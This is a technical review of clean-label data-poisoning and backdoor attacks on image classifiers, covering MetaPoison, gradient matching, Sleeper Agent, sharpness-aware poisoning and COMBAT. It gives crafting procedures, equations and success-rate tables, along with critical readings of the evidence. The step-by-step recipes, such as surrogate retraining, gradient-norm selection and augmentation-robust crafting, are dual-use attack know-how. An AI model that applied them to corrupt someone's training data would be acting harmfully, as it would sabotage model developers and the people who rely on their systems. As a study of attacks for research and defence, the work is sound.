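Later in 2020, Geiping and colleagues dropped the staggered ensemble and used gradient matching on a single fixed surrogate. Against ResNet-18 victims, with a budget of 1% and a bound of 16, this succeeded 90% of the time. In the same setting, the full MetaPoison procedure with 24 surrogates succeeded 42.50% (± 8.33) of the time and took many times as much computation.

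The two objectives are more closely related than they look. With a look-ahead of a single step, the attacker's loss on the copy is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)\big)\approx\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta)-\alpha\,\big\langle\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta),\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)\big\rangle$$

To lower the attacker's loss, the attacker must increase the inner product of the training gradient and the gradient of that loss. Gradient matching does nearly the same, but it uses only the gradient of the poisons and divides the inner product by the lengths of the gradients. This division may be important because, without it, a few surrogates with very long gradients can dominate an average over many stages of training.

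The comparison does not show that staggering is useless, because the methods differed in other ways. Besides using eight starting points, Geiping and colleagues applied random crops and flips to the poisons during crafting, as their victims did in training. MetaPoison omits these crops and flips by default and was originally tuned for a smaller bound. A fair test would run gradient matching on staggered checkpoints and on a single trained network, with everything else equal. The closest experiment in the paper used an ensemble of fully trained networks. It gave gradient matching a modest but steady improvement, although gradient matching did not depend on extra networks as MetaPoison did.

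An attacker who uses a single network must choose how long to train it. Training for 20 epochs could be enough with a bound of 16, but not with a bound of 8. (Geiping and colleagues print a bound of 8 for both cases, but the bound in the case they call easier must be 16.) Their victims trained for 40 epochs, so a surrogate can work well with half as much training as the victim if the bound allows large changes.

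One explanation is that a tight bound leaves a poison less room to resemble the target, so it matters more that the surrogate's gradients resemble those of a well-trained victim. If this is right, MetaPoison's briefly trained surrogates may be a poor choice for tight bounds, though MetaPoison obtained its results with a bound of 8 plus a slight change of colours. The pretraining experiment compares single checkpoints with each other, so it doesn't test the effect of using several together.

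### Many checkpoints from one training run

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Ensemble Protection*, came closer to isolating the effect of training stage. They saved checkpoints at equal intervals while training a single ResNet-18, then crafted poisons on all of them at once. The surrogates therefore share one initialization and training path, and differ only in how far training has gone.

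Their aim, unlike that of a targeted attack, is to stop anyone from training an accurate model on the data without permission. They make small changes to every training image so that the checkpoints classify it as a particular wrong class. The method succeeds if a model trained on these images has low accuracy on clean test images.

To measure how similar the checkpoints were, Chen and colleagues first computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at epochs 24, 48, 72, 96 and 120. They then compared the gradients for each pair of checkpoints. The gradients were close to orthogonal, much like those of five networks with different architectures. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and two unrelated directions in a space that large are nearly orthogonal anyway. The attacker therefore learns little from the best pixel change for one checkpoint about the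 best change for another checkpoint of the same network. That fits the finding that MetaPoison's poisons overfit to a single epoch, although these gradients come from a simpler loss with no look-ahead.

They then compared 30 checkpoints from one run with a conventional ensemble of 30 separately trained networks, covering five architectures with six random seeds each. The baseline was AdvPoison, an earlier method that crafts poisons on one trained network and takes about as much total computation as the checkpoint method. The bound was only 2. The table gives the percentage test accuracy of CIFAR-10 victims, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. A ResNet-18 trained on clean data reaches 94.56%.

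| Surrogates | Epochs of surrogate training | ResNet-18 | SENet-18 | VGG16 | DenseNet-121 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trained network | 40 | 41.35 | 40.54 | 52.22 | 43.28 | 48.04 |
| 30 checkpoints of one ResNet-18 | 120 | 19.92 | 17.81 | 28.12 | 18.07 | 22.48 |
| 30 separate networks | 3,600 | 16.32 | 16.91 | 29.19 | 16.74 | 20.34 |

Poisons crafted on the checkpoints left the victims with about half the accuracy that poisons crafted on the single network did, and came within 4 points of the conventional ensemble on every victim. Four of the five victims had architectures that the checkpoint method had never used. Two refinements aligned the images' features with those of the wrong class and reduced noise in the updates, and with them the checkpoint method did better than the plain ensemble on all five victims. The benefit levelled off at around 30 checkpoints, and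 using 120 was not reliably better.

This is the clearest evidence that checkpoints from different stages of one run can substitute for separately trained networks. However, the attack alters the whole training set, so there are no clean images to counteract the poisons. Variety among checkpoints may help less when the attacker can poison only 1% of the data and has to overcome the effect of the other 99%.

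### Differentiating through whole training runs

MetaPoison works backward through only two training steps because doing so for a complete run seemed impractical. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that can handle a complete run. It saves only a few intermediate states of the network and recreates the others by repeating parts of the training with the same random choices. Storage then grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, but the attacker has to do additional training.

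With ordinary training recipes, even exact derivatives were often infinite or no help in improving the data. Engstrom and colleagues therefore modified the recipe so that small changes in the data affected the trained network more smoothly. Among other things, they moved the normalization layers, replaced one kind of pooling with another and scaled down the network's output.

One experiment used the method for an attack that lowers overall accuracy. The attack altered 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images (2.5%) and could set their pixels and labels to any valid values, so the poisons were not clean-label. Each update involved training a new network from random weights, on freshly shuffled data that included the current poisons, and differentiating through all 12 epochs. Test accuracy fell from 92% to 78%, while the best earlier attack lowered it by less than one percentage point under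 the same constraints.

Here each update uses one complete, poisoned run, whereas MetaPoison averages over 24 short segments of clean runs. Restarting still matters because the new weights and data order keep successive updates from fitting the same training path. The mismatch between the crafting objective and the attack's success also largely disappears, because the attacker optimizes the loss of a fully trained network and can measure in each new run how well the poisons work.

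The transfer test replaced the smooth recipe with a standard one. The same poisons lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6%, a drop of 10.2 points compared with about 14 on the recipe used for crafting. Roughly 70% of the damage carried over to a victim that differed in several details of architecture and training, but the two recipes are still similar. Most of the gradient-matching poisons in the 2020 benchmark failed when transferred from ResNet-18 to VGG11, which is a much larger change.

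## What does retraining the surrogate during crafting add?

Gradient matching fits the poisons to a surrogate trained on clean data, but the victim trains on poisoned data from the first step and may reach weights that no clean network would have. MetaPoison's two-step look-ahead narrows this difference only slightly. In 2021 Souri and colleagues introduced Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack that goes further by retraining the surrogate on the poisoned dataset several times during crafting. They argue that without this retraining, the poisons overfit to a cleanly trained network.

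*Sleeper Agent* introduced periodic retraining of the surrogate on the poisons. The idea can be wrongly credited to *Witches' Brew* because *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) attributes a strategy of "ensemble and re-initialization" to both that paper and MetaPoison. Geiping and colleagues did test ensembles in *Witches' Brew*, but their algorithm uses one clean network and never updates its weights. Their restarts and random crops and flips apply to the poisons, not to the surrogate.

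### The Sleeper Agent algorithm

The attacker chooses a small patch as the trigger, a source class whose patched images the victim should mislabel, and the label those images should get. The poisons come from the class with that label and do not contain the patch. Crafting then runs as follows:

1. The attacker trains the surrogate on clean data, for 40 epochs on CIFAR-10.
2. For every image in the intended class, the attacker computes the gradient of the training loss, and selects the images with the longest gradients as poisons.
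3. The attacker adds random changes within the perturbation bound.
4. The attacker takes 250 optimization steps, each of which turns the poisons' average gradient towards the gradient of the attacker's goal. The goal is a low loss on patched source images under the wrong label, averaged over a sample of training images.
5. At regular intervals during these steps, the attacker retrains the surrogate on the whole dataset, including the current poisons, and continues from the new weights.

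The retraining factor T sets how often the last step happens. With T = 4, the attacker retrains after steps 50, 100, 150 and 200. If $\Delta^{(r)}$ stands for the poisons after step $r$, the weights used for crafting are

$$\theta_0=\mathrm{Train}(\text{clean data}),\qquad \theta_j=\mathrm{Train}\big(\Delta^{(50j)}\big)\quad\text{for } j=1,2,3,4$$

and the 50 steps that follow each training run minimize $\mathcal{B}(\Delta,\theta_j)$, the same alignment loss as before.

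In the earlier example of a network with two weights, the attacker's goal had the gradient (3, 4), and crafting had brought the poisons' gradient to (4, 3), for a cosine of 0.96. Suppose that after retraining, the goal's gradient is still (3, 4) but the same poisons now have the gradient (5, 0). The cosine falls to 15/25 = 0.6, and $\mathcal{B}$ rises from 0.04 to 0.4. An attacker who retrains can spend the next 50 steps repairing this loss of alignment, which a fixed surrogate would not have revealed.

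Retraining is still only an approximate repair. Each block of steps holds $\theta_j$ fixed and does not account for how further changes to the poisons would alter it. The last 50 steps also change the poisons after the final retraining, so no surrogate trains on the finished set. Because every surrogate is fully trained, the attacker checks alignment only at the end of a run, whereas the victim also passes through all the earlier weights.

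The published procedure is unclear about how many times the surrogate is retrained for some values of T. The printed algorithm retrains it whenever the step number is a multiple of $\lfloor 250/(T+1)\rfloor$, except at step 250. This gives four retrainings for T = 4, but three for T = 2 (after steps 83, 166 and 249) and nine for T = 8 (every 27 steps, ending at step 243). If the experiments followed this rule, the extra retraining probably did little to improve the poisons, since only one step remained for T = 2 and seven for T = 8, but it would have added computation.

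It matters more whether each retraining starts from fresh random weights or continues from the current ones. Souri and colleagues say that the victim is re-initialized but do not say whether the surrogate is. With fresh weights, the attacker would craft against five different initializations in turn, and some of the benefit could come from that variety rather than from training on poisons. Retraining from fresh weights on clean data at the same steps would separate the two effects, but the published ablations do not include this test. In the closest comparison, an ensemble of four clean ResNet-18 surrogates without retraining reached 74.81%, while one surrogate retrained with T = 4 reached 85.27%. The difference of about 10 points has a standard error of about 7, so variety alone might explain most of the gain.

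### How much success rises with T

Souri and colleagues varied T on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 1% and a bound of 16. The surrogate and victim were both ResNet-18, and all four versions selected poisons by gradient norm.

| Retraining factor | Attack success (standard error) |
|---|---|
| T = 0 | 63.49% (± 6.13) |
| T = 2 | 70.66% (± 6.66) |
| T = 4 | 85.27% (± 5.90) |
| T = 8 | 86.48% (± 6.26) |

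If the rows are independent, the difference between any two has a standard error of 8.5 to 9 points. The rise of nearly 22 points from T = 0 to T = 4 is about two and a half times that, which is reasonably good evidence that retraining helps. The 7-point rise from T = 0 to T = 2 could easily be chance, and even the 15-point rise from T = 2 to T = 4 is less than twice its standard error. So the table does not show that two retrainings are too few, or where the benefit begins to level off. Souri and colleagues chose T = 4 because T = 8 took much longer and brought no considerable improvement. The data support that as a practical choice, though they are too noisy to rule out a real gain of several points from T = 8.

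These calculations may overstate the uncertainty in the comparisons. Much of the variation comes from the pair of classes, because some pairs are much easier to attack than others. If every row used the same pairs, the comparisons are more precise than the separate errors imply, but calculating how much more requires the results for each pair. With T = 4, success exceeded 95% in most trials, so a minority of poor results must have pulled the average down to 85%.

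On ImageNet, retraining with T = 2 raised success from 22.00% (± 5.65) to 44.00% (± 6.73), with a budget of 0.05% and a bound of 16. The difference is again about two and a half times its standard error. But retraining also changed how the surrogate was trained. The first surrogate was a pretrained network downloaded from torchvision, while the retrained surrogates and the victims both followed a new 80-epoch schedule. Some of the improvement may therefore come from using the victim's training recipe rather than from exposing the surrogate to poisons.

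Souri and colleagues also checked whether the proposed mechanism operates in victim networks. They trained one network on clean data, one on poisons made without retraining or selection, and one on poisons made with both. In each epoch, they measured the cosine between the poisons' gradient and the gradient of the attacker's goal. (For the clean network, they used unaltered images of the intended class instead of poisons.) Alignment was far better when the poisons were made with both retraining and selection, which suggests that the improvement at the surrogate's weights carries over to the victim's whole training run. Because no network was trained on poisons made with only one of the two, however, the comparison does not show how much retraining contributed.

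In all these tests, the victim had the same architecture as the surrogate. The tests show that retraining helps poisons transfer to a new random seed, and perhaps to small differences in training, such as the victim's 80 epochs on CIFAR-10 against the surrogate's 40. They do not show that retraining helps against an unseen victim. The black-box tests in the same paper do not show this either, because the single-surrogate attack used T = 4 and all the mixed ensembles used T = 0. In principle, retraining could make transfer worse by fitting the poisons more closely to how one architecture responds to them. The ablation covers only backdoor attacks, so it does not measure how much a targeted attack would gain from retraining.

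### Choosing poisons by gradient norm

Sleeper Agent's other addition is to choose images with long gradients in the second step. Gradient matching ignores the length of the poisons' gradient, so even well-aligned poisons can fail if the gradients of the clean images outweigh theirs. Choosing images with long gradients gives the poisons more weight in training. On a trained network, these are mostly images that are hard for the network to classify. With a budget of 1% on CIFAR-10, the attacker uses 500 of the 5,000 images in the class, so the selection takes the tenth with the longest gradients.

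Souri and colleagues tested the two additions separately and together, again with ResNet-18 as both surrogate and victim:

| | Random choice of images | Longest gradients |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 33.95% (± 4.57) | 63.49% (± 6.13) |
| Retraining | 59.42% (± 5.78) | 85.27% (± 5.90) |

Retraining raised the attack's success rate by about 25 percentage points with randomly chosen images and about 22 with selected ones. Selection raised it by about 30 points without retraining and 26 with it. Each gain is at least two and a half times its standard error. The difference between the two gains from retraining is well within the noise, and so is the 4-point advantage of selection alone over retraining alone. The simplest interpretation is that each addition makes the attack succeed on roughly another quarter of all patched images, and that neither makes the other redundant. All four versions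 place the patch at random positions. Fixing it in the bottom-right corner, without either addition, gave a success rate of only 19.25% (± 3.01).

Selection takes less compute than retraining, since it needs one gradient per candidate image and no further training. The attacker selects images once, on the clean surrogate, and the printed algorithm does not revise the choice after retraining, although an image with a long gradient at first may have a short one later. Selection also requires that the attacker can choose which images to alter, which Souri and colleagues justify by imagining an attacker who spreads their own pictures online. Retraining requires the rest of the training set or a good substitute for it. The original gradient-matching attack needs neither, only the images to be poisoned and a trained network.

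Long gradients do not make up for using images from the wrong classes. When Souri and colleagues selected the images with the longest gradients from all ten classes instead of only the intended one, success fell to 41.90% (± 7.16) with the same 1% budget. Raising the budget to 3% increased success to 66.51% (± 6.90), still below the result for a 1% budget with images of the intended class. This makes sense because training on an image with the intended label can directly teach the network to give that label, while the other images can only help indirectly.

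Testing a defence against a ready-made version of Sleeper Agent at its default settings does not necessarily test it against the attack that reached 85%. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library of attacks and defences, includes its own version of Sleeper Agent. By default, it does not retrain the surrogate and chooses images at random, which corresponds to the weakest cell of the table above. Even when a user turns retraining on, the default is one epoch each time, compared with 40 in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Souri and colleagues. The default perturbation bound also differs (0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 25 on the scale used here), so the published rates would not apply directly.

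### Perturbing the weights instead of retraining

Retraining produces a few examples of what a poisoned network might look like. He and colleagues try to prepare for many such networks at once without training any of them. Ideally, they would consider every network that fits the poisoned data well, find the one on which the attack works worst, and improve the poisons for that network. Since nobody can search that set, they search close to one trained surrogate:

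$$\min_{\Delta\in\mathcal{C}}\ \max_{\|v\|\le\rho}\ \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta^*+v)$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the surrogate's trained weights, $v$ is a change to those weights, and $\rho$ is the maximum length of $v$, which He and colleagues set to 0.05. If the attacker's loss stays low even at the worst nearby weights, the surrogate lies in a flat region of that loss, and the hope is that the poison will also affect a retrained network. The idea comes from sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for flat regions of the ordinary loss so that networks perform better on new data.

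To find the worst change approximately, the attacker moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the attacker's loss fastest:

$$\hat v=\rho\,\frac{a(\theta^*)}{\|a(\theta^*)\|}$$

where $a(\theta)$ is again the gradient of the attacker's goal. In the example where $a$ is (3, 4), $\hat v$ is (0.03, 0.04), and the move raises the attacker's loss by about 0.25. The attacker then aligns the poisons' gradient with $a(\theta^*+\hat v)$ instead of $a(\theta^*)$. As long as the surrogate stays fixed, neither $\hat v$ nor the new gradient depends on the poisons, so the attacker needs to compute them only once.

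He et al. added this step to gradient matching and Sleeper Agent. The table shows success rates on CIFAR-10 with a 1% budget and ResNet-18 as both surrogate and victim.

| Attack | Bound 16 | Bound 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching (targeted) | 72.9% (± 3.4) | 35.4% (± 3.1) |
| With perturbed weights | 80.1% (± 3.5) | 48.4% (± 2.8) |
| Sleeper Agent (backdoor) | 90.9% (± 2.2) | 31.5% (± 4.2) |
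| With perturbed weights | 98.1% (± 2.6) | 49.3% (± 3.7) |

At a bound of 8, the gains of 13 and 18 points are about three times their standard errors. At a bound of 16, both gains are 7 points, which is about twice the standard error for Sleeper Agent and less than twice for gradient matching. The pattern is the same for targeted attacks on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. At a bound of 8, success rose from 62.1% to 86.8%, while at 16 it stayed near 90%.

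The results support the method better than the explanation for it. A network trained from new random weights presumably ends much further than 0.05 from $\theta^*$, so flatness near one surrogate guarantees nothing about that network. The version built on gradient matching also uses a $\theta^*$ trained on clean data, although the theory calls for weights trained on the poisons. The attack may instead work better because the gradient at slightly worse weights is more typical of the gradients during a victim's training.

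These results also don't show that perturbing the weights can replace retraining, because the perturbation step is added to Sleeper Agent and doesn't replace any of its parts. In the closest test, He and colleagues compared perturbing the weights with averaging over several architectures and initializations. They report that perturbed weights did better than small ensembles and about as well as larger ones, in much less time. The results don't include a comparison of perturbed weights at T = 0 with ordinary Sleeper Agent at T = 4.

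He and colleagues also report two inconsistent rates for Sleeper Agent at a bound of 16 on VGG11 victims, 85.8% in one table and 31.9% in another, while stating that they crafted all poisons on ResNet-18. The lower rate agrees with the 31.96% that Souri and colleagues found for the same transfer. The higher one seems to come from crafting on VGG11 itself. The ResNet-18 rates above do not have this inconsistency.

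### Training the surrogate and the trigger in turn

Some attacks update the surrogate so often that crafting and retraining become one process. He and colleagues also tested one such attack, Error-Min, which alters every training image so that networks learn little of use from the data. It alternates between training the surrogate on the altered images and updating the alterations. When they also perturbed the surrogate's weights in each round, the victims' test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 21.2% to 10.9%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing.

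Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, in *COMBAT*, published in 2024, apply the same principle to a clean-label backdoor. Their attacker trains a second network, the generator, which produces a faint pattern for each image to serve as its trigger. For every batch of training images, the attacker does two things:

1. The attacker adds the generator's patterns to some images of the intended class and updates the surrogate on the whole batch, as a victim would.
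2. The attacker updates the generator so that the surrogate assigns the intended label to any image with a pattern on it.

The surrogate thus learns from the poisons throughout its training, but the poisons are still changing during that time. The victim trains only on the final versions. Sleeper Agent instead trains each surrogate for many epochs on one fixed set of poisons, but it uses only a few surrogates.

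Huynh and colleagues compared training the generator and surrogate alternately with training the generator against a fixed, clean surrogate. On CIFAR-10, alternating did clearly better, especially when the bound on the pattern was small. This agrees with the Sleeper Agent ablation and comes from a different attack and research group. It is also a more direct comparison than adding a whole new method to an old one. But like the ablation, it compares a surrogate trained on poisons with a clean one, and doesn't test whether more frequent updates are better than a few complete retrainings.

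With a bound of 10, the full COMBAT attack reached 97.73% success on victims with the surrogate's architecture, while Sleeper Agent reached 60.90% with a bound of 12. We can't infer much about the value of alternated training from this gap, because the two attacks differ in other ways. COMBAT places the trigger itself in the training images, and its 5% budget alters half of the intended class on CIFAR-10. Huynh and colleagues also measured success on poisoned test images generally, even though Sleeper Agent crafts its poisons for a single source class.

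Optimizing the trigger together with the surrogate can also lead the generator to learn patterns that fool any network, poisoned or not, which makes the attack evasion rather than a backdoor. When Huynh and colleagues trained victims on clean data, the patterns still produced the intended label 91.29% of the time. They therefore added a penalty whenever a separate clean network misclassified a patterned image. The rate on clean victims then fell to 6.60%, while the rate on poisoned victims stayed near 98%. Evaluations of attacks with learned triggers need to include clean victims, or they may count errors the poisons did not cause. Sleeper Agent passes this test, since its patch had almost no effect on a clean network.

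The 2025 metagradient attack of Engstrom and colleagues takes retraining furthest, with a complete new training run for every update. Its success suggests that retraining many more than a handful of times can work. But the attack had a different aim and its poisons were not clean-label, so it doesn't show how much Sleeper Agent would gain from a T above 8.

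## How well do poisons survive changes in the victim's training settings?

Retraining the surrogate prepares poisons for new random weights, but a victim with the expected architecture may still use different training settings. In tests from 2020, data augmentation (random cropping and flipping of training images) cut the success rate of gradient-matching poisons from 100% to 32.5%. Including the same crops and flips when crafting the poisons recovered most of that loss. Changes in learning rate and batch size seem to matter less, though the evidence is thinner. Success fell most when the victim used a different training method, such as training from scratch instead of fine-tuning, or learning without labels.

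### Random crops and flips

In Geiping and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, victim training flips each image half the time, pads it with a 4-pixel border, and crops it back to its original size at a random position. The crop has 9 possible positions in each direction, so with the flip there are 162 versions of every image. Over 40 epochs, a given poison has only about a 22% chance of appearing at least once exactly as the attacker made it. A perturbation that depends on precise pixel positions will therefore rarely reach the victim intact.

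Developers have a strong reason to augment their training data. When Schwarzschild and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10, crops and flips raised test accuracy from 87.10% to 94.96%. An attack that works only without augmentation therefore mainly threatens less accurate networks, which few people would want to use.

Geiping and colleagues measured the effect with ResNet-18 as both surrogate and victim, a budget of 1% and a bound of 16:

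| Surrogates | Augmentation during crafting | Victim augments | Attack success (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | 100.00% (± 0.00) |
| 1 | No | Yes | 32.50% (± 12.27) |
| 8 | No | Unclear | 78.75% (± 11.77) |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 91.25% (± 6.14) |

The rise from 32.5% to 91.25% is about four times its standard error, so it is convincing even with only ten cases.

The row for eight surrogates appears to describe victims trained without augmentation, but then seven extra surrogates would have lowered success from 100% to 78.75%. Geiping and colleagues conclude from the table that augmentation during crafting can replace an ensemble of eight, which makes sense only if those victims did train with augmentation. On that reading, the ensemble recovered 46 of the percentage points lost to augmentation. The 12.5-point difference between the ensemble and the single surrogate with augmentation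 is smaller than its standard error, so the two would be about equally good, but the ensemble requires training eight networks instead of one.

### Differentiating through the augmentation

To craft poisons that survive cropping and flipping, the attacker crops and flips them before computing the alignment loss $\mathcal{B}$, then calculates how each original pixel affects that loss. At every optimization step, Geiping and colleagues randomly shift and crop each poison, and sometimes flip it. They then resample the image to its original size by bilinear interpolation, which makes each new pixel a weighted average of the four nearest old ones.

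The weights in that average depend only on positions, not on the colours of the pixels. For a given draw $\tau$, the augmentation is therefore a fixed matrix $A_\tau$, and the chain rule gives the derivative the attacker needs:

$$\tilde{x}=A_\tau(x+\Delta),\qquad \nabla_\Delta\mathcal{B}=A_\tau^{\top}\,\nabla_{\tilde{x}}\mathcal{B}$$

Here $x+\Delta$ is a poison and $\tilde{x}$ is its augmented version.

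Suppose the draw shifts a row of pixels by a quarter of a pixel, so that one new pixel equals 0.75 times old pixel $a$ plus 0.25 times its neighbour $b$. If brightening the new pixel by one unit would lower $\mathcal{B}$ by 0.004, then each unit added to $a$ lowers $\mathcal{B}$ by 0.003 through this pixel, and each unit added to $b$ lowers it by 0.001. For a flip, the derivative at a pixel on the left of the augmented image applies to the mirror-image pixel on the right of the original.

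Because the draw changes at every step, the 250 steps together approximate minimizing the average loss over all draws, $\mathbb{E}_\tau[\mathcal{B}]$. This resembles MetaPoison's use of surrogates, except that the image varies instead of the network. The attacker needs no additional training runs to produce these variations.

The attacker still has to guess which augmentation the victim will use, and in this table the guess was right. The table does not include victims that rotate images or change their colours, so it can't show how much a wrong guess would weaken the attack. It also lacks poisons crafted with augmentation but tested on victims without it. Geiping and colleagues say that crafting with augmentation increases transferability as well as robustness to augmentation, but separating those two benefits would require results for that combination.

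### Learning rate, batch size and regularization

Huang and colleagues tested a wider range of settings with MetaPoison. They crafted poisoned dog images for ten target bird images, using a learning rate of 0.1, batches of 125 images, and no regularization or augmentation. They then trained 30 victims per target with each alternative set of training settings, keeping the surrogate's six-layer architecture and a poison budget of 1%. Large changes in learning rate or batch size, or the addition of crops and flips, reduced success only modestly.

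That last result is surprising given gradient matching's drop from 100% to 32.5%. One possible explanation is that MetaPoison averages over 24 surrogates, which may discourage fragile patterns. Another is its slight remapping of colours, which follows the same rule at every pixel and so survives any crop or flip. The victims also differed in architecture and bound, and no experiment separates these explanations.

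MetaPoison succeeded less often in a later test with a more demanding training recipe. Huang and colleagues had originally reported success rates of 40% to 90% across their own architectures and class pairs. When Geiping and colleagues ran MetaPoison against a six-layer network trained with augmentation, momentum and weight decay (a form of regularization), it succeeded 35.00% (± 11.01) of the time. The training recipe may explain part of this difference, but the targets and perturbation limits also changed.

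Gradient matching has had one unplanned test in which the surrogates and victims were trained differently. For ImageNet, Geiping and colleagues used downloaded pretrained networks as surrogates but trained the victims on their own 40-epoch schedule. With a budget of 0.05% and a bound of 8, the poisons succeeded on 80% of ResNet-18 victims. That rate has a standard error of about 13 points, because it comes from ten cases with one victim each, and the experiment didn't include a surrogate trained on the victims' schedule for comparison. The mismatch didn't prevent the attack, but it may have weakened it. Sleeper Agent's gain from retraining on ImageNet may come partly from removing the same mismatch.

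In 2025, the metagradient attack also lost some of its effect when the victim switched to a standard training recipe. Xu and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the recipe, so they left the question open.

### Victims that use only part of the data

An attacker may also fail to get every poison into the victim's training set. Geiping and colleagues simulated this on ImageNet by discarding a random part of the poisoned dataset before training the victim. The attack succeeded in all five runs when they discarded half the data, and in three of five when they discarded 70%.

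Five runs are too few to measure a drop in the success rate. Three successes in five are compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%, and five in five with any rate above about 48%. The test also discards clean images along with poisons, so the poisons remain the same share of what is left. It does not cover a victim who misses most of the poisons but keeps all the clean images.

Huang and colleagues came closer to that case by crafting 5,000 poison dogs for one target bird, using every dog in the CIFAR-10 training set, and then giving victims only 500 of them. Over six repetitions with 300 victims each, the average attacker's loss was lower with these 500 than with 500 poisons crafted as a complete set from the same photographs. Poisons can evidently work without the rest of the set they were crafted with. Huang and colleagues suggest that having more pixels to adjust makes the optimization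 easier, much as very large networks can be easier to train, but did not test this explanation.

The finding also affects how to read MetaPoison's published success rates. In their main experiments, Huang and colleagues crafted one set of 5,000 poisons and varied the budget by taking subsets of it. At a 1% budget, the victim trained on 500 poisons, but the crafting procedure had 5,000 images to work with. Attacks that craft exactly 500 poisons do not have this advantage.

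### How earlier attacks failed under ordinary training

Schwarzschild and colleagues showed in 2020 that earlier attacks depended strongly on the setups in their original papers. They reproduced four attacks close to their original settings, then changed one aspect at a time, running 100 trials per test. Two of the attacks, feature collision and convex polytope, are targeted. The clean-label backdoor makes images harder to classify and then adds a visible patch. The hidden-trigger backdoor gives poisons the same features as patched images without showing the patch. In all but the clean-label backdoor, the victim fine-tunes a pretrained network.

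The table gives success rates in percent. "Augmentation" here includes normalization, which rescales the colour channels, and Adam and SGD are two common optimizers.

| Attack | Original setting | Augmentation, Adam | Augmentation, SGD | Pretrained on different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92 | 42 | 51 | 16 |
| Convex polytope | 88 | 37 | 12 | 100 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86 | Not tested | 1 | 2 |
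| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69 | Not tested | 11 | 25 |

Augmentation and normalization more than halved the success of both targeted attacks, even when the optimizer stayed the same. Schwarzschild and colleagues also say that networks trained with SGD are much harder to poison than those trained with Adam. This was true for convex polytope, whose success rate fell another 25 points to 12% with SGD. (Their main text gives 19.09%, but either figure is far below the original 88%.) Feature collision did slightly better with SGD, though the 9-point difference could be chance.

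In the attacks on pretrained networks, the attacker still crafts poisons on the same network that the victim fine-tunes, so these drops are not transfer gaps in the usual sense. Instead, better training seems to make the network itself harder to poison. The test accuracy of the small network used for feature collision rose from 73.96% in the original setting to 85.91% with augmentation, normalization and SGD. The near-total failure of the clean-label backdoor may have a simpler cause. Its patch measures 3 by 3 pixels and sits in a corner, where a random crop can easily cut it off.

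The last column shows results from Schwarzschild and colleagues, who corrected a flaw in the original tests of transfer learning. In those tests, the victim fine-tuned on images already used to pretrain the network. Schwarzschild and colleagues instead pretrained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. This more realistic setup made feature collision and the hidden-trigger backdoor much weaker, but convex polytope succeeded in every trial.

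The size of the victim's training set affects an attack's success even when the share of poisons stays at 1%. As the set grew from 500 to 50,000 images, convex polytope's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, while the clean-label backdoor's rose from 6% to 92%. Which attack does better at the same share of poisons can therefore depend on how much data the victim uses.

Training from scratch had the largest effect. In the standardized benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% of the time when the victim froze a pretrained ResNet-18 that the attacker also had, but only 3% of the time when the victim trained a ResNet-18 from random weights. Both tests used a poison budget of 1% and a perturbation bound of 8, though the fine-tuning set was much smaller. The difference reflects the loss of the known, fixed weights that such attacks rely on.

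### Victims that learn without labels

A victim can differ further from the surrogate by using another learning paradigm, such as contrastive learning. The victim first trains a network to learn features without labels. Training creates two randomly altered versions of each image, and the network learns to give both versions similar features and different images dissimilar ones. The victim then uses the labels to train a simple classifier on these features.

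Liu, Backes and Zhang (2023), in *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks*, tested poisons on victims of both kinds. Their poisons alter the entire training set to lower accuracy on all test images, so the results do not carry over directly to attacks that poison 1% of the data to hit a single target. The table gives the test accuracy, in percent, of ResNet-18 victims on CIFAR-10 with a bound of 8. Lower numbers mean a stronger attack. SimCLR, BYOL and MoCo are contrastive methods.

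| Poisons crafted for | Supervised victim | SimCLR victim | BYOL victim | MoCo victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poisons | 94.59 | 91.18 | 92.00 | 91.43 |
| Supervised learning (Error-Min) | 18.47 | 88.81 | 89.31 | 89.34 |
| SimCLR | 93.80 | 38.70 | 87.34 | 78.68 |
| Both paradigms | 37.34 | 35.43 | 38.61 | 30.98 |

Error-Min poisons severely degrade a supervised victim but barely affect a contrastive one. Poisons crafted for SimCLR work on contrastive victims but barely affect supervised ones, and they lose most of their effect on BYOL. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to how the poisons work. Most supervised poisons add patterns that reveal an image's class, so the network learns the patterns instead of the content. Contrastive poisons make the two versions of an image easy to match, and their patterns separate the classes much less clearly.

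The method in the last row tries to minimize the accuracy of whichever learning algorithm resists best:

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \max_{k}\ \mathrm{Acc}_k(\Delta)$$

Here $\mathrm{Acc}_k(\Delta)$ is the test accuracy after training on the poisoned data with algorithm $k$. Since the attacker cannot try every algorithm, Liu and colleagues alternate between the two paradigms. They train a surrogate with a general contrastive loss and adjust the poisons, then continue with the supervised loss and adjust them again. The highest accuracy any of six algorithms reached was 41.72%, compared with 89.34% for Error-Min. But alternating weakens the attack on the supervised victim, whose accuracy rises from 18% to 37%.

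This works only if both paradigms share most of one surrogate. With two separate surrogates, the highest accuracy was 84.11%, and Liu and colleagues suggest that changes computed on unrelated networks act partly as noise for each other. So an attacker who wants to cover more kinds of victim has to do more than add a surrogate for each.

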